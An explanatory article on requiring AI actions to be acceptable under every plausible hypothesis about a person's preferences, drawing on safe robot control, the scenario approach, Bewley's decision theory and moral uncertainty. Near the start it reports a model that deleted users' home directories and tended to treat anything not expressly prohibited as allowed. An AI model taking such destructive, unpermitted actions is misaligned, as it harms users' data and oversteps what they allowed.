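# Requiring AI actions to be acceptable under every plausible hypothesis about human preferences

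## Choosing for someone whose preferences are uncertain

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on a person's behalf needs a description of what that person wants, and the description is nearly always incomplete. People leave things out of their instructions, behave in ways that fit several interpretations, and often have not made up their minds. One proposal for acting despite this uncertainty is the unanimity rule, under which the system keeps a list of hypotheses about the person's preferences and takes only actions that are acceptable under every plausible one. The rule adapts a method from robot control, where engineers who do not know exactly how a machine will move look for a plan that is safe in every model of the machine they consider.

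An assistant program might have to decide whether to leave a person's old files alone, delete them, or move them to an archive. The person has said only that the disk is nearly full. They may just want more space, but some of the files may be the last copies of something.

In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which the model, running with full access to the computer, tried to overwrite a setting for a temporary directory and wiped the user's home directory instead. A rule about preferences would probably not have prevented this, because the model made an error in carrying out a command. Another of the model's tendencies is more relevant to preferences. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had warned in the system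 card (a developer's description of a model's tested behaviour) that the model could treat anything not expressly prohibited as allowed. Under the unanimity rule, an assistant could not treat a person's silence about the old files as permission to delete them.

### Reward functions, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by collecting rewards. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, standing for how good it is by someone's preferences. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. "Delete any file that has an exact copy elsewhere and archive the rest" is a policy. The *return* of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects over $T$ steps, and since chance affects how things turn out, one usually works with the expected return, the average over the ways things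 might go. For a reward function $r_i$ and a policy $p$, call this the value $V_i(p)$:

$$V_i(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (which files are where) and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in that state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a robot's rewards and to its costs. If the assistant handles all the old files at once, $T$ is 1 and the return is a single reward. If it goes folder by folder, the rewards add up, so a gain of 10 in one folder outweighs a loss of 6 in the next.

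Describing someone's preferences with a reward function assumes that those preferences satisfy certain axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists five and proves that, given four background assumptions, a reward function can express a person's goals if and only if all five hold. If someone's preferences break one of the axioms, no list of reward functions will contain a correct description of them.

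The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. As Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences they represent. So someone has to choose where to put the zero. In the file example, leaving the files alone has value 0 under every hypothesis, so a positive number means "better than doing nothing" and a negative number means "worse than doing nothing". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, similarly gave a simulated robot's starting position value 0 under every hypothesis in one version of their planner. The robot then tends to stay put when it knows very little about what its designer wanted.

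### Hypotheses and evidence

A *preference hypothesis* is a reward function, or a set of limits such as "never delete photographs", that might describe what the person wants. The assistant has three: under hypothesis 1 the person wants space, under hypothesis 2 the person mildly wants space, and under hypothesis 3 some of the files are irreplaceable.

The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Suppose the priors for hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose also that a person would make the remark about the full disk with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1, 0.6 under hypothesis 2 and 0.2 under hypothesis 3. After the person makes the remark, multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.6, gives the posteriors, which are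 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The figures 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 are made up, and a working system needs a principled source for them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, get them from one assumption about people: faced with a set of options $C$, a person picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. If the person picks $c^*$, the posterior probability of a reward function $r$ is then

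$$P(r \mid c^*) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}\; P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the prior and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random and the posterior equals the prior. As $\beta$ grows very large, any hypothesis under which $c^*$ was not among the best options drops out altogether. A surprising range of behaviour fits this mould. Choosing between two demonstrations fits it, and so does pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off, since the person could have let it carry on.

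More evidence of the same kind does not always reduce uncertainty about preferences. In *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass, and she does not think of lava. The robot would behave the same way on dirt and grass whatever reward she gave lava, so her reward function is no evidence about lava. The posterior therefore still includes both hypotheses in which lava is harmless and hypotheses in which it is ruinous.

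In problems like Alice's, the candidate reward functions form a continuum, so no program can check every one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a *sample*, a finite number of hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior. The *plausible set* is the list of hypotheses against which the system checks an action. It may be such a sample, or it may be the full list with the least likely hypotheses removed. A sample can miss a hypothesis that matters. With ten independent draws from the posterior above, the chance that hypothesis 3 never appears is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With thirty draws, it is about 4%.

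### The unanimity rule

An *objective* is a quantity to make as large as possible, and a *constraint* is a condition to meet. Many control problems have one of each. Vignola and colleagues illustrate theirs with a car that must reach a goal without hitting the tyres in its way. The car should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit $d$. Lowering the cost further once it is within the limit gains nothing, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit. Because nobody knows the car's dynamics exactly, they enforce the constraint in each of a finite number of sampled models of how the car moves.

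The unanimity rule has the same shape, with preference hypotheses in place of models of motion:

1. Permit a policy $p$ only if its value $V_i(p)$ is at least the threshold $t_i$ for every hypothesis $i$ in the plausible set $H$.
2. Among the permitted policies, choose the best by some further objective $g$.

In one line:

$$\max_{p}\; g(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(p) \ge t_i \;\; \text{for all } i \in H$$

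The threshold $t_i$ is the lowest acceptable value under hypothesis $i$. The further objective $g$ could be the amount of disk space freed, speed, or the average value over the hypotheses. The constraint contains no probabilities, but they are used earlier to decide which hypotheses belong to $H$, and they may also appear in $g$.

Here are the values for the old files.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Leave alone | Delete | Archive |
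|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wants space | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2: mildly wants space | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 3: some files are irreplaceable | 0.1 | 0 | −40 | 2 |
| Passes with every threshold at 0? | | yes | no | yes |

With every threshold at 0, deleting the files scores well above the threshold under hypotheses 1 and 2 but below it under hypothesis 3. The rule forbids deletion because an action must meet the threshold under every hypothesis. Archiving passes with values of 4, 3 and 2, and leaving the files alone passes because its value equals the threshold. In the second step, the choice between these two actions depends on $g$. The assistant archives the files if $g$ is the average value or the space freed, but leaves them where they are if $g$ is the least effort for the assistant.

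The verdict on deletion does not depend on the size of the loss, so it would be the same with −1 in place of −40. It would also be the same if hypothesis 3 had a probability of 0.01, as long as hypothesis 3 stayed in the plausible set. Removing hypothesis 3 from the set would make deletion acceptable.

Economists use a similar rule to describe people who are unsure of their own tastes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) uses a model from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) to represent such a person by a set of utility functions, the economist's counterpart of reward functions. The person ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set agrees, and otherwise reserves judgment. On the figures above, archiving ranks higher than leaving the files alone, and deletion is unranked relative to either. The *default action* is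 what the agent does when the rule permits nothing else, which here is leaving the files alone. If the thresholds are set at the value of the default action, the unanimity rule permits exactly those options that rank at least as high as the default. It therefore forbids deletion, which goes beyond the ranking, because the ranking alone doesn't determine what to do with an option that is unranked relative to the default.

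Other methods use the same table differently. The expected-value rule chooses the action with the highest average value across the hypotheses, weighted by probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* as the default for moral decisions. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, then bargain and vote over what to do. Newberry and Ord (2021) work out this method in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Adjustable caution allows a setting between the average and the worst case, for example by averaging over only the worst tenth of cases.

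### One person, several people, or morality itself

The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have so far described uncertainty about *one person's preferences*. That person presumably either minds losing the files or does not, and the assistant doesn't know which. Evidence changes the probabilities, and asking the person might settle the matter in a minute, unless the person is undecided too, as in Kurata and Nakamura's model.

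The same three numbers could instead be shares of a group whose members disagree. Suppose ten colleagues share a disk. Six want space, three mildly want space, and one keeps irreplaceable files on it. Everyone's preferences are known, so asking more questions will not remove the disagreement. Szabo and Modgil mostly use this reading in *Accounting for Context* (2026). If half of a population wants a robot to follow moral rules and half wants it to judge by consequences, each view gets a weight of 0.5. They add that such weights can equally express one person's confidence in the two views.

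The double reading is convenient, but it can hide the fact that the two readings raise different questions. The unanimity rule expresses caution about misjudging someone when it is applied to one person, but it gives each person a veto when it is applied to the ten colleagues. Being more cautious doesn't settle whether anyone should have a veto over a shared disk, because that is a question about fairness and power.

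Another kind of uncertainty is about *which moral theory is right*. MacAskill and colleagues give the case of Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether buying the meal is morally permissible. Her hypotheses are moral theories, and their probabilities are her degrees of belief in them, which philosophers call *credences*.

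Newberry and Ord set out a moral decision in a table much like the one for the files. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry for dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that also counts the welfare of animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that includes all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. No dish is permissible on all four views. The file example is easier in this respect because it was constructed to include an option that is acceptable under every hypothesis.

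The same formal rules work for all three kinds of uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to moral uncertainty. Moral theories replace individuals, a theory's scores for the options replace an individual's utilities, and credences act as voting weights, much as larger member states carry more votes in the European Council. Ecoffet and Lehman implement this approach in code, treating each moral theory as the equivalent of a reward function with a credence attached. They train agents on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. Their methods include a credence-weighted sum and two forms of voting, and the same code would run if the reward functions described three guesses about one person's files.

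The numbers in different rows may not share a unit. For the files, 10 and −40 are both meant to measure gains and losses to the same person, so it makes at least rough sense to say that the loss is four times the gain. Comparing stakes across moral theories is harder. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and MacAskill and colleagues see no intuitive answer as to under which theory the stakes are higher.

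For AI systems, the unanimity rule is mainly a proposal for handling uncertainty about one person's preferences and uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Disagreement among several people belongs to social choice theory, which matters to the rule mainly as the source of the voting procedures used in a moral parliament.

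## The model from robot control: constraints that hold in every sampled model of the world

The unanimity rule is modeled on a robot-control method that has to work while the robot is still learning. Vignola and colleagues want their car to stay within its cost limit on every attempt, including the first.

One precaution is to check each policy against the worst model of the car that still fits the data, but these models form a continuum, and finding the worst one is generally intractable. Earlier algorithms used heuristics for this step and lost their guarantees. Vignola and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, checking a finite number of randomly sampled models is enough.

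### The algorithm

The algorithm models the car's motion with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its mean is the best single prediction of the next state for each state and action. Its standard deviation is small near past observations and large elsewhere. Each function drawn from the process is a complete model of how the car moves.

Each attempt at the task is an episode of $T$ steps, and the algorithm runs as follows:

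1. Before learning starts, draw $M$ models from the Gaussian process.
2. At the start of each episode, clip every model to what the data allow. If a model moves the car 1.4 metres in one step and the data allow between 0.8 and 1.2, the clipped model moves it 1.2.
3. Keep only the policies whose expected cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ in every one of the $M$ clipped models. Here $d$ is the real limit and $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin.
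4. Among these, choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model, provided that it also passes through states uncertain enough to be informative.
5. Run that policy for one episode, add the observations to the data, and return to step 2. Stop when no remaining policy is informative enough, and then choose the best one that meets the cost constraint.

Each draw has to be a whole function so that it describes the same car at every time step. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, criticise an older method for guarding against the worst case separately at each step. That method might plan for a car that responds too weakly to the steering at one step and too strongly at the next, although the real car does not change in between. The resulting plan is more cautious than it needs to be.

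The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ is there because even the best of the draws will be slightly wrong. If a draw's prediction is within $\zeta$ of the truth in every coordinate, for every state and action, then the expected cost of any policy under that draw differs from its true expected cost by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2\, C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of coordinates in the state, $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step, and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise in the car's motion. The number of steps enters squared because an error at one step puts the car in a slightly different state, which can change all the later costs as well.

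By the safety theorem, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy that passes step 3 in any episode has a true expected cost of at most $d$. The proof rules out two failures, each with probability at most $\delta$: all $M$ draws may be more than $\zeta$ from the true dynamics, or the true dynamics may lie outside the range that the data supposedly allow. If neither happens, some draw is within $\zeta$ of the truth, and clipping cannot move it farther away. A policy that passes has an expected cost of at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under that draw, so its true expected cost is at most $d$. The constraint must hold in every draw so that nobody needs to know which one is close.

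The algorithm also needs at least one safe policy before learning begins. Vignola and colleagues assume that some policy has an expected cost of at most $d - \Delta$, for some positive $\Delta$, under every model that is admissible at that point. They choose $\zeta$ small enough to keep $\Delta_\zeta$ below $\Delta$. Because the clipped models never leave the initial set, this policy continues to satisfy the constraint as long as the true dynamics stay within the range that the data allow, so the algorithm still has a safe policy to use. They note that without some prior knowledge of this kind, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

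Here, a policy is "safe" if its average cost over many runs stays within a limit. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 50 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 5, so it counts as safe under a limit of 6.

### How many models to draw

The number of draws comes from a lemma that Vignola and colleagues take over from Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Suppose that a single draw is within $\zeta$ of the truth with probability at least $q$. Then all $M$ independent draws miss with probability at most $(1-q)^M$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

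$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - q)}, \qquad q = \exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)\right)$$

The number $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the prior mean, in a norm that measures both the size and the irregularity of the departure. The function $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, because a random function rarely stays inside a narrow tube.

If one draw in 100 is close enough to the truth, then $q = 0.01$. For a 95% chance of at least one close draw, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the formula gives $\log 0.05 / \log 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so 299 draws are enough. If only one draw in 1,000 is close enough, 2,995 draws are needed.

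Realistic values of $q$ can be much smaller than that, because a draw has to be close in every coordinate at once. If the chance is one in ten for each coordinate, a system with two coordinates has $q = 0.01$. A system with seven, like the race car below, has $q = 10^{-7}$ and needs about 30 million draws. The number of draws needed also grows quickly as $\zeta$ shrinks. For one common family of Gaussian processes, Prajapat and colleagues show that their bound rises exponentially in a power of $1/\zeta$. They used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples to compute the range of positions a simulated car might reach.

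In the lemma, the true dynamics can be any fixed function that satisfies the bound $B$, and they do not have to be a random draw from the Gaussian process.

### Pendulums, carts and a race car

Vignola and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The limit applied to the pendulum's angular speed in one task and the cart's distance from the centre in the other. They ran each task with five random seeds and 30 sampled models. The algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the constraint only on the mean model broke the limit in both tasks.

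These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them. If one draw in 100 were close enough to the truth, 30 draws would include a close one only about 26% of the time. Vignola and colleagues chose 30 to match the amount of computation a rival algorithm uses, and they call the lemma's figure a conservative worst case. The theorem also does not cover the shortcut used in the main runs, which draws each step's motion separately instead of drawing whole functions. In a side comparison, the version with whole functions drawn in advance also had no violations, while a version that drew new functions every episode had small violations on the cart-pole task.

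The race car was real and was driven by remote control at 60 commands a second. Gaussian processes are too slow for a problem of this size, so an ensemble of five neural networks replaced the sampled models. Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions recorded with a safe but mediocre policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes and three seeds, the car improved on the original policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs during training.

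Three seeds on one car are weak evidence, but the comparison is fair because both versions started from the same trained networks and differed only in whether the constraint applied to the ensemble's average or to each member. The same contrast appeared in five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, where the full algorithm consistently met the constraint and earned about as much reward as the average-only version. On the cart-pole task, five networks were enough for safety. Adding more widened the margin below the limit and slightly lowered performance, as expected, since each additional model can only rule policies out.

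### The scenario approach

An older method, which Calafiore and Campi set out for control design in 2006, also enforces a constraint in a finite number of random cases, but its guarantee is different. In the *scenario approach*, each scenario is an independent draw of whatever is uncertain, and the designer finds the best plan that satisfies the constraint in all of them. The plan's *violation probability* is the chance that it would break the constraint in a fresh draw from the same distribution. If the problem is convex (roughly, any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable), this probability is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \beta$, as long as the number of scenarios $N$ satisfies

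$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that the designer can adjust. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $n = 10$, this is $200 \times (6.908 + 10)$, or 3,382 scenarios.

Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) note in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* that the number of scenarios in this formula grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$, and that the bound holds for any distribution. Cutting $\beta$ to one in a million therefore raises the number only from 3,382 to 4,764. Lowering the violation probability $\varepsilon$ takes many more scenarios. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ with 95% confidence requires 7,992, even with only one variable to adjust. For normally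 distributed uncertainty, they reduce this to 969 by tightening the constraint by a factor of 1.2, although their proof covers only the limit of very small $\varepsilon$.

The bound limits the total probability of the hypotheses about preferences that the plan violates, but the plan may still be unacceptable under the true hypothesis. Suppose some of the old files are irreplaceable, but the posterior probability of that hypothesis is only 0.0001. There is then a 71% chance that none of the 3,382 draws includes it. If none does, the assistant may delete the files, and the guarantee still holds because the violated hypothesis has far less than 1% of the probability. This may be a reasonable risk if the posterior is well calibrated, so that hypotheses with probability 0.0001 turn out true about once in 10,000 cases. If it is badly calibrated, the guarantee gives the owner of the files little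 assurance.

Vignola and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own theorem, which concerns one fixed truth. To cover this case, they also assume a known bound $B$ on how far the truth can lie from the prior mean.

### Carrying the method over to preferences

Now suppose that the dynamics are known and the person's reward function is not. The counterpart of the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ is then easy to find (the derivation is the author's own). Let $r^*$ be the true reward function, and suppose that a sampled reward function $r_m$ is within $\zeta$ of it for every state and action. A policy $p$ passes through the same states with the same probabilities whichever reward function is correct, so

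$$|V_m(p) - V^*(p)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |r_m(s_t,a_t) - r^*(s_t,a_t)|\right] \;\le\; T\zeta$$

If acceptability means a return of at least $b$, the assistant should therefore require a return of at least $b + T\zeta$ under every sampled hypothesis. As long as one of the samples is close to the truth, every policy that meets this requirement is acceptable under the true reward function. The margin $T\zeta$ grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$, because an error in the reward function doesn't change which states a policy reaches.

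Suppose the values for the old files are totals over ten steps, and $\zeta = 0.1$. The threshold then rises from 0 to 1. Archiving still passes, with values of 4, 3 and 2. Leaving the files alone now fails, which is absurd, because its value is 0 by definition under every hypothesis and so cannot be wrong. The sensible fix is to exempt the default action from the margin. If the default's value is not fixed by definition, and the threshold is whatever the default would earn under each hypothesis, then the action's return and the default's return can each be off by $T\zeta$, so the margin has to double.

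The hard part is estimating $q$, which requires judging how likely a random reward function is to lie within $\zeta$ of the person's real one in every state, including states nobody thought about, like the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*. If the person cares about something that none of the candidate reward functions can express, $q$ may be zero, in which case more draws won't help.

Computation, on the other hand, gets easier. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why in terms of *state-action frequencies*. The frequency $\mu(s,a)$ measures how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the return is the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. With known dynamics, the return is therefore linear in the reward function and also linear in $\mu$. Grand-Clément uses this to find the policy whose worst return over a finite list of reward functions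 is highest. If one fixes a threshold for each hypothesis instead and adds a further objective with its own reward function $g$, the unanimity rule becomes

$$\max_{\mu}\; \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,g(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) \ge t_i \;\;\text{for all } i \in H$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the frequencies that the dynamics make possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. (Grand-Clément works with returns that discount later rewards, but the argument for $T$ steps is the same if the frequencies also keep track of the step.) A linear program is convex, so the scenario bound applies too, with one variable for each pair of a state and an action. For a toy problem with five states and two actions, 3,382 hypotheses drawn from the posterior are enough for the guarantee above. For an assistant with access to a real computer,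 the number of variables would be astronomical.

Uncertain dynamics are harder to handle because changing the dynamics changes the frequencies, so the return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantity. The standard efficient methods need an extra assumption, typically that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. When rewards and dynamics are both uncertain, and rewards can depend on the next state, even computing one fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists for all cases.

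The linear program's solution may be a random policy, and randomness can get around a veto. Suppose the assistant archives the files with probability 20/21 and deletes them with probability 1/21. Under hypothesis 3, on which some of the files are irreplaceable, the expected value is $(20 \times 2 - 40)/21 = 0$, which just meets the original threshold of 0. The value averaged over the hypotheses is about 3.54, compared with 3.5 for always archiving. If $g$ is the average value, the program's solution will be this gamble, which destroys the files about one time in 21. This happens because the threshold, like the robot's limit on expected cost, applies to an average and not to every run. To forbid deletion outright, the rule has to apply to each action the assistant might take, not only to the policy's average.

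### Where the analogy fails

The robot starts with a policy that engineers know to be safe. In the race-car experiment, this policy had already driven the car through 25,000 transitions. For preferences, the natural candidate for a safe starting point is the default action, but it may not be acceptable to everyone. Kira has to eat something, but none of the three dishes is permissible on all four of her moral views.

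A bigger difference is that a robot learns about its dynamics simply by moving, because it can compare the state after each step with its prediction. In their 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues discard any sampled model whose predictions miss the observed state by more than a model close to the true dynamics could. Zieglmeier and colleagues go further and build their scenarios entirely from the controller's past prediction errors. A motion-capture system could measure even the race car's cost. As the data accumulate, the range of plausible models narrows and more policies satisfy the constraints in all of them.

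An assistant that archives a folder can see that the folder has moved, but not how much the person minds. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and it does not know which is which. Each later reward is worth 0.9 times the one before. If the agent never sees the rewards, it gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin every time, which is worth 5 on average. If it sees them, it can toss a coin once and then stick with the better action, which is worth 9.5 on average. An assistant is usually somewhere between these two cases, because people sometimes react to what it does and it can ask them questions. But without such feedback the rule will be as restrictive after a year as on the first day, and even plentiful feedback may not single out one hypothesis. The closest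 counterpart to the robot's search for informative states would be a requirement to ask questions.

The sampled models of the car also differ only in how the car moves. They share one cost function, so a limit of 15 means the same amount of lost energy in all of them. Preference hypotheses differ in the cost function itself, and each has its own zero point and unit. Dividing all of hypothesis 3's numbers by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it lowers archiving's value from 2 to 0.2, so archiving no longer meets the threshold of 1.

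## The case for requiring acceptability under every plausible hypothesis

Economists worked out a version of the unanimity rule decades before anyone proposed it for AI systems. They wanted to describe how people choose when they don't know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Frank Knight had called this situation uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where people know the probabilities.

### Leaving the status quo only for something better on every view

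The standard theory of rational choice assumes that a person can rank any two options. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) dropped this assumption and added one he called inertia, under which a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), he set out to make inertia precise and defend it as rational.

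Bewley's decision maker has a whole set $\Pi$ of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. In the form used by Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, option $x$ is at least as good as option $y$ if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set:

$$x \succsim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_{s} \pi_s\, u(x_s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} \pi_s\, u(y_s) \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

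Here $x_s$ is what the person gets from $x$ in state $s$, and $u$ is the person's utility function. If the set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. Adding a distribution can only reduce the number of pairs the person can rank.

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment as the status quo. Suppose it cures 60% of patients. If the evidence on a new treatment fits any cure rate from 50% to 80%, a doctor who follows Bewley's rule stays with the old one, even though most of that range lies above 60%. If further trials narrow the range to 65% to 80%, the doctor switches.

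In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) treat each distribution as the opinion of one expert, such as an epidemiologist advising a prime minister in March 2020. Every expert then has a veto. When the experts all agree, the decision maker can convince other people that the choice is right, which the paper, following earlier work, calls objective rationality. This is probably the rule's most attractive feature for a system that acts on someone else's behalf. If the assistant archives the old files, it can justify that to the owner whichever of the three hypotheses turns out to be correct.

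As in Kurata and Nakamura's model, the ranking alone would not protect the files. Lopomo and colleagues call an option *maximal* if no other option is strictly better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option. A finite menu always has a maximal option but may have no optimal one. Deleting the files is maximal because neither archiving them nor leaving them alone is better under hypothesis 1, so without inertia the assistant could delete them.

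### From beliefs to preferences

Bewley's decision maker knows what they want but is unsure about the world, whereas the assistant may know exactly what each command will do to the files but be unsure what the owner wants. The simplest way to apply the rule to the assistant is to replace the set of distributions with a set of reward functions.

We can also get the same result from Bewley's rule unchanged by treating the correct preference hypothesis as the unknown state and letting $\Pi$ contain every possible assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses. An action that does at least as well as the default under each hypothesis also does at least as well on any weighted average. Conversely, $\Pi$ includes the assignment that gives hypothesis 3 a probability of 1, so an action that passes under every assignment must pass under hypothesis 3 alone, and the same holds for the other hypotheses.

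This makes the unanimity rule look rather extreme, since the assistant is not that ignorant. Suppose it is confident that hypothesis 3, on which some files are irreplaceable, has a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and that hypothesis 1 is twice as likely as hypothesis 2. The average value of deletion is then between about 1.9 and 6.9. Because this is always positive, Bewley's rule, applied to that range of probabilities, would let the assistant delete the files, while the unanimity rule would still forbid it.

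One reason to require that an action be acceptable under every plausible hypothesis, rather than on average, is that an average is meaningful only if the hypotheses measure value in the same unit. The stricter rule depends only on whether an action is better or worse than the default under each hypothesis, which doesn't depend on the unit. Another reason is that the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses are unreliable, and the stricter rule uses them only to decide which hypotheses are plausible.

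### How the rule differs from maximin

*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst-case value across the hypotheses is highest. People often confuse it with the unanimity rule because both guard against bad cases, but maximin is an objective and the unanimity rule is a constraint. Suppose the assistant could also compress the files in place, which frees more space than archiving but makes them slightly harder to open.

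| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Worst value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Compress | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 |

Maximin picks archiving because its worst value, 2, is the highest of the three. The unanimity rule permits all three actions because it requires only that an action be acceptable under every hypothesis, not that its worst value be as high as possible. If the assistant then chooses by average value, it compresses the files, which yields one unit less than archiving under hypothesis 3 but five more under hypothesis 1.

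Maximin's choice also depends on the units. Multiplying all of hypothesis 3's numbers by ten doesn't change the preferences they describe, but the worst values become 3 for archiving and 7 for compressing, so maximin now picks compressing. The unanimity rule still permits the same three actions. But maximin always gives an answer, even when every option is worse than the threshold under some hypothesis. In that case it picks the one with the highest worst value, while the unanimity rule permits nothing.

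Bastianello and colleagues study a procedure in which the decision maker follows the experts when they all agree and uses maximin otherwise. The idea comes from Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, who proved that two conditions lead to exactly this procedure. The full ranking must agree with the experts whenever they are unanimous, and it must rank a guaranteed outcome above an uncertain option unless every expert thinks the uncertain option is at least as good.

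But the combination can lead to regret. Bastianello and colleagues describe climate scientists who agree that there is a one-third chance that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but have no idea how to divide the other two thirds between medium and high. Suppose policy A works if sensitivity is low or high, and policy B works if it is medium or high. Everyone agrees that B has a two-thirds chance of working, while A's chance could be barely over one third, so maximin picks B. Tomorrow the scientists will learn whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies work. If it isn't, A's chance is still at least one third, but B's could be almost zero, so maximin switches to A. So the decision maker can predict today that they may regret choosing B and will never be glad they did.

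Bewley's ranking produces no such reversal if the decision maker updates each distribution separately. A and B are unranked today and tomorrow, so under Bewley's inertia assumption the decision maker keeps whichever policy is already in place. Bastianello and colleagues repair the combined procedure by adding experts to the group, but each added expert can veto, so unanimous verdicts become rarer.

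### The argument for a cautious AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for applying a rule of this kind to very capable AI. He argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that the usual training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well. Even with unlimited observation, several causal explanations can still fit the data. A system that settles on the wrong one may be confidently wrong about whether an action will kill people.

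He therefore wants the system to keep track of every plausible hypothesis and to reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. He reasons that the correct hypothesis is one of the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts major harm, the correct one doesn't either, and the action is safe.

The same reasoning applies to what people would count as harm. Bengio would rather describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and have the system consider every plausible interpretation. He prefers this to having humans label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit to those examples.

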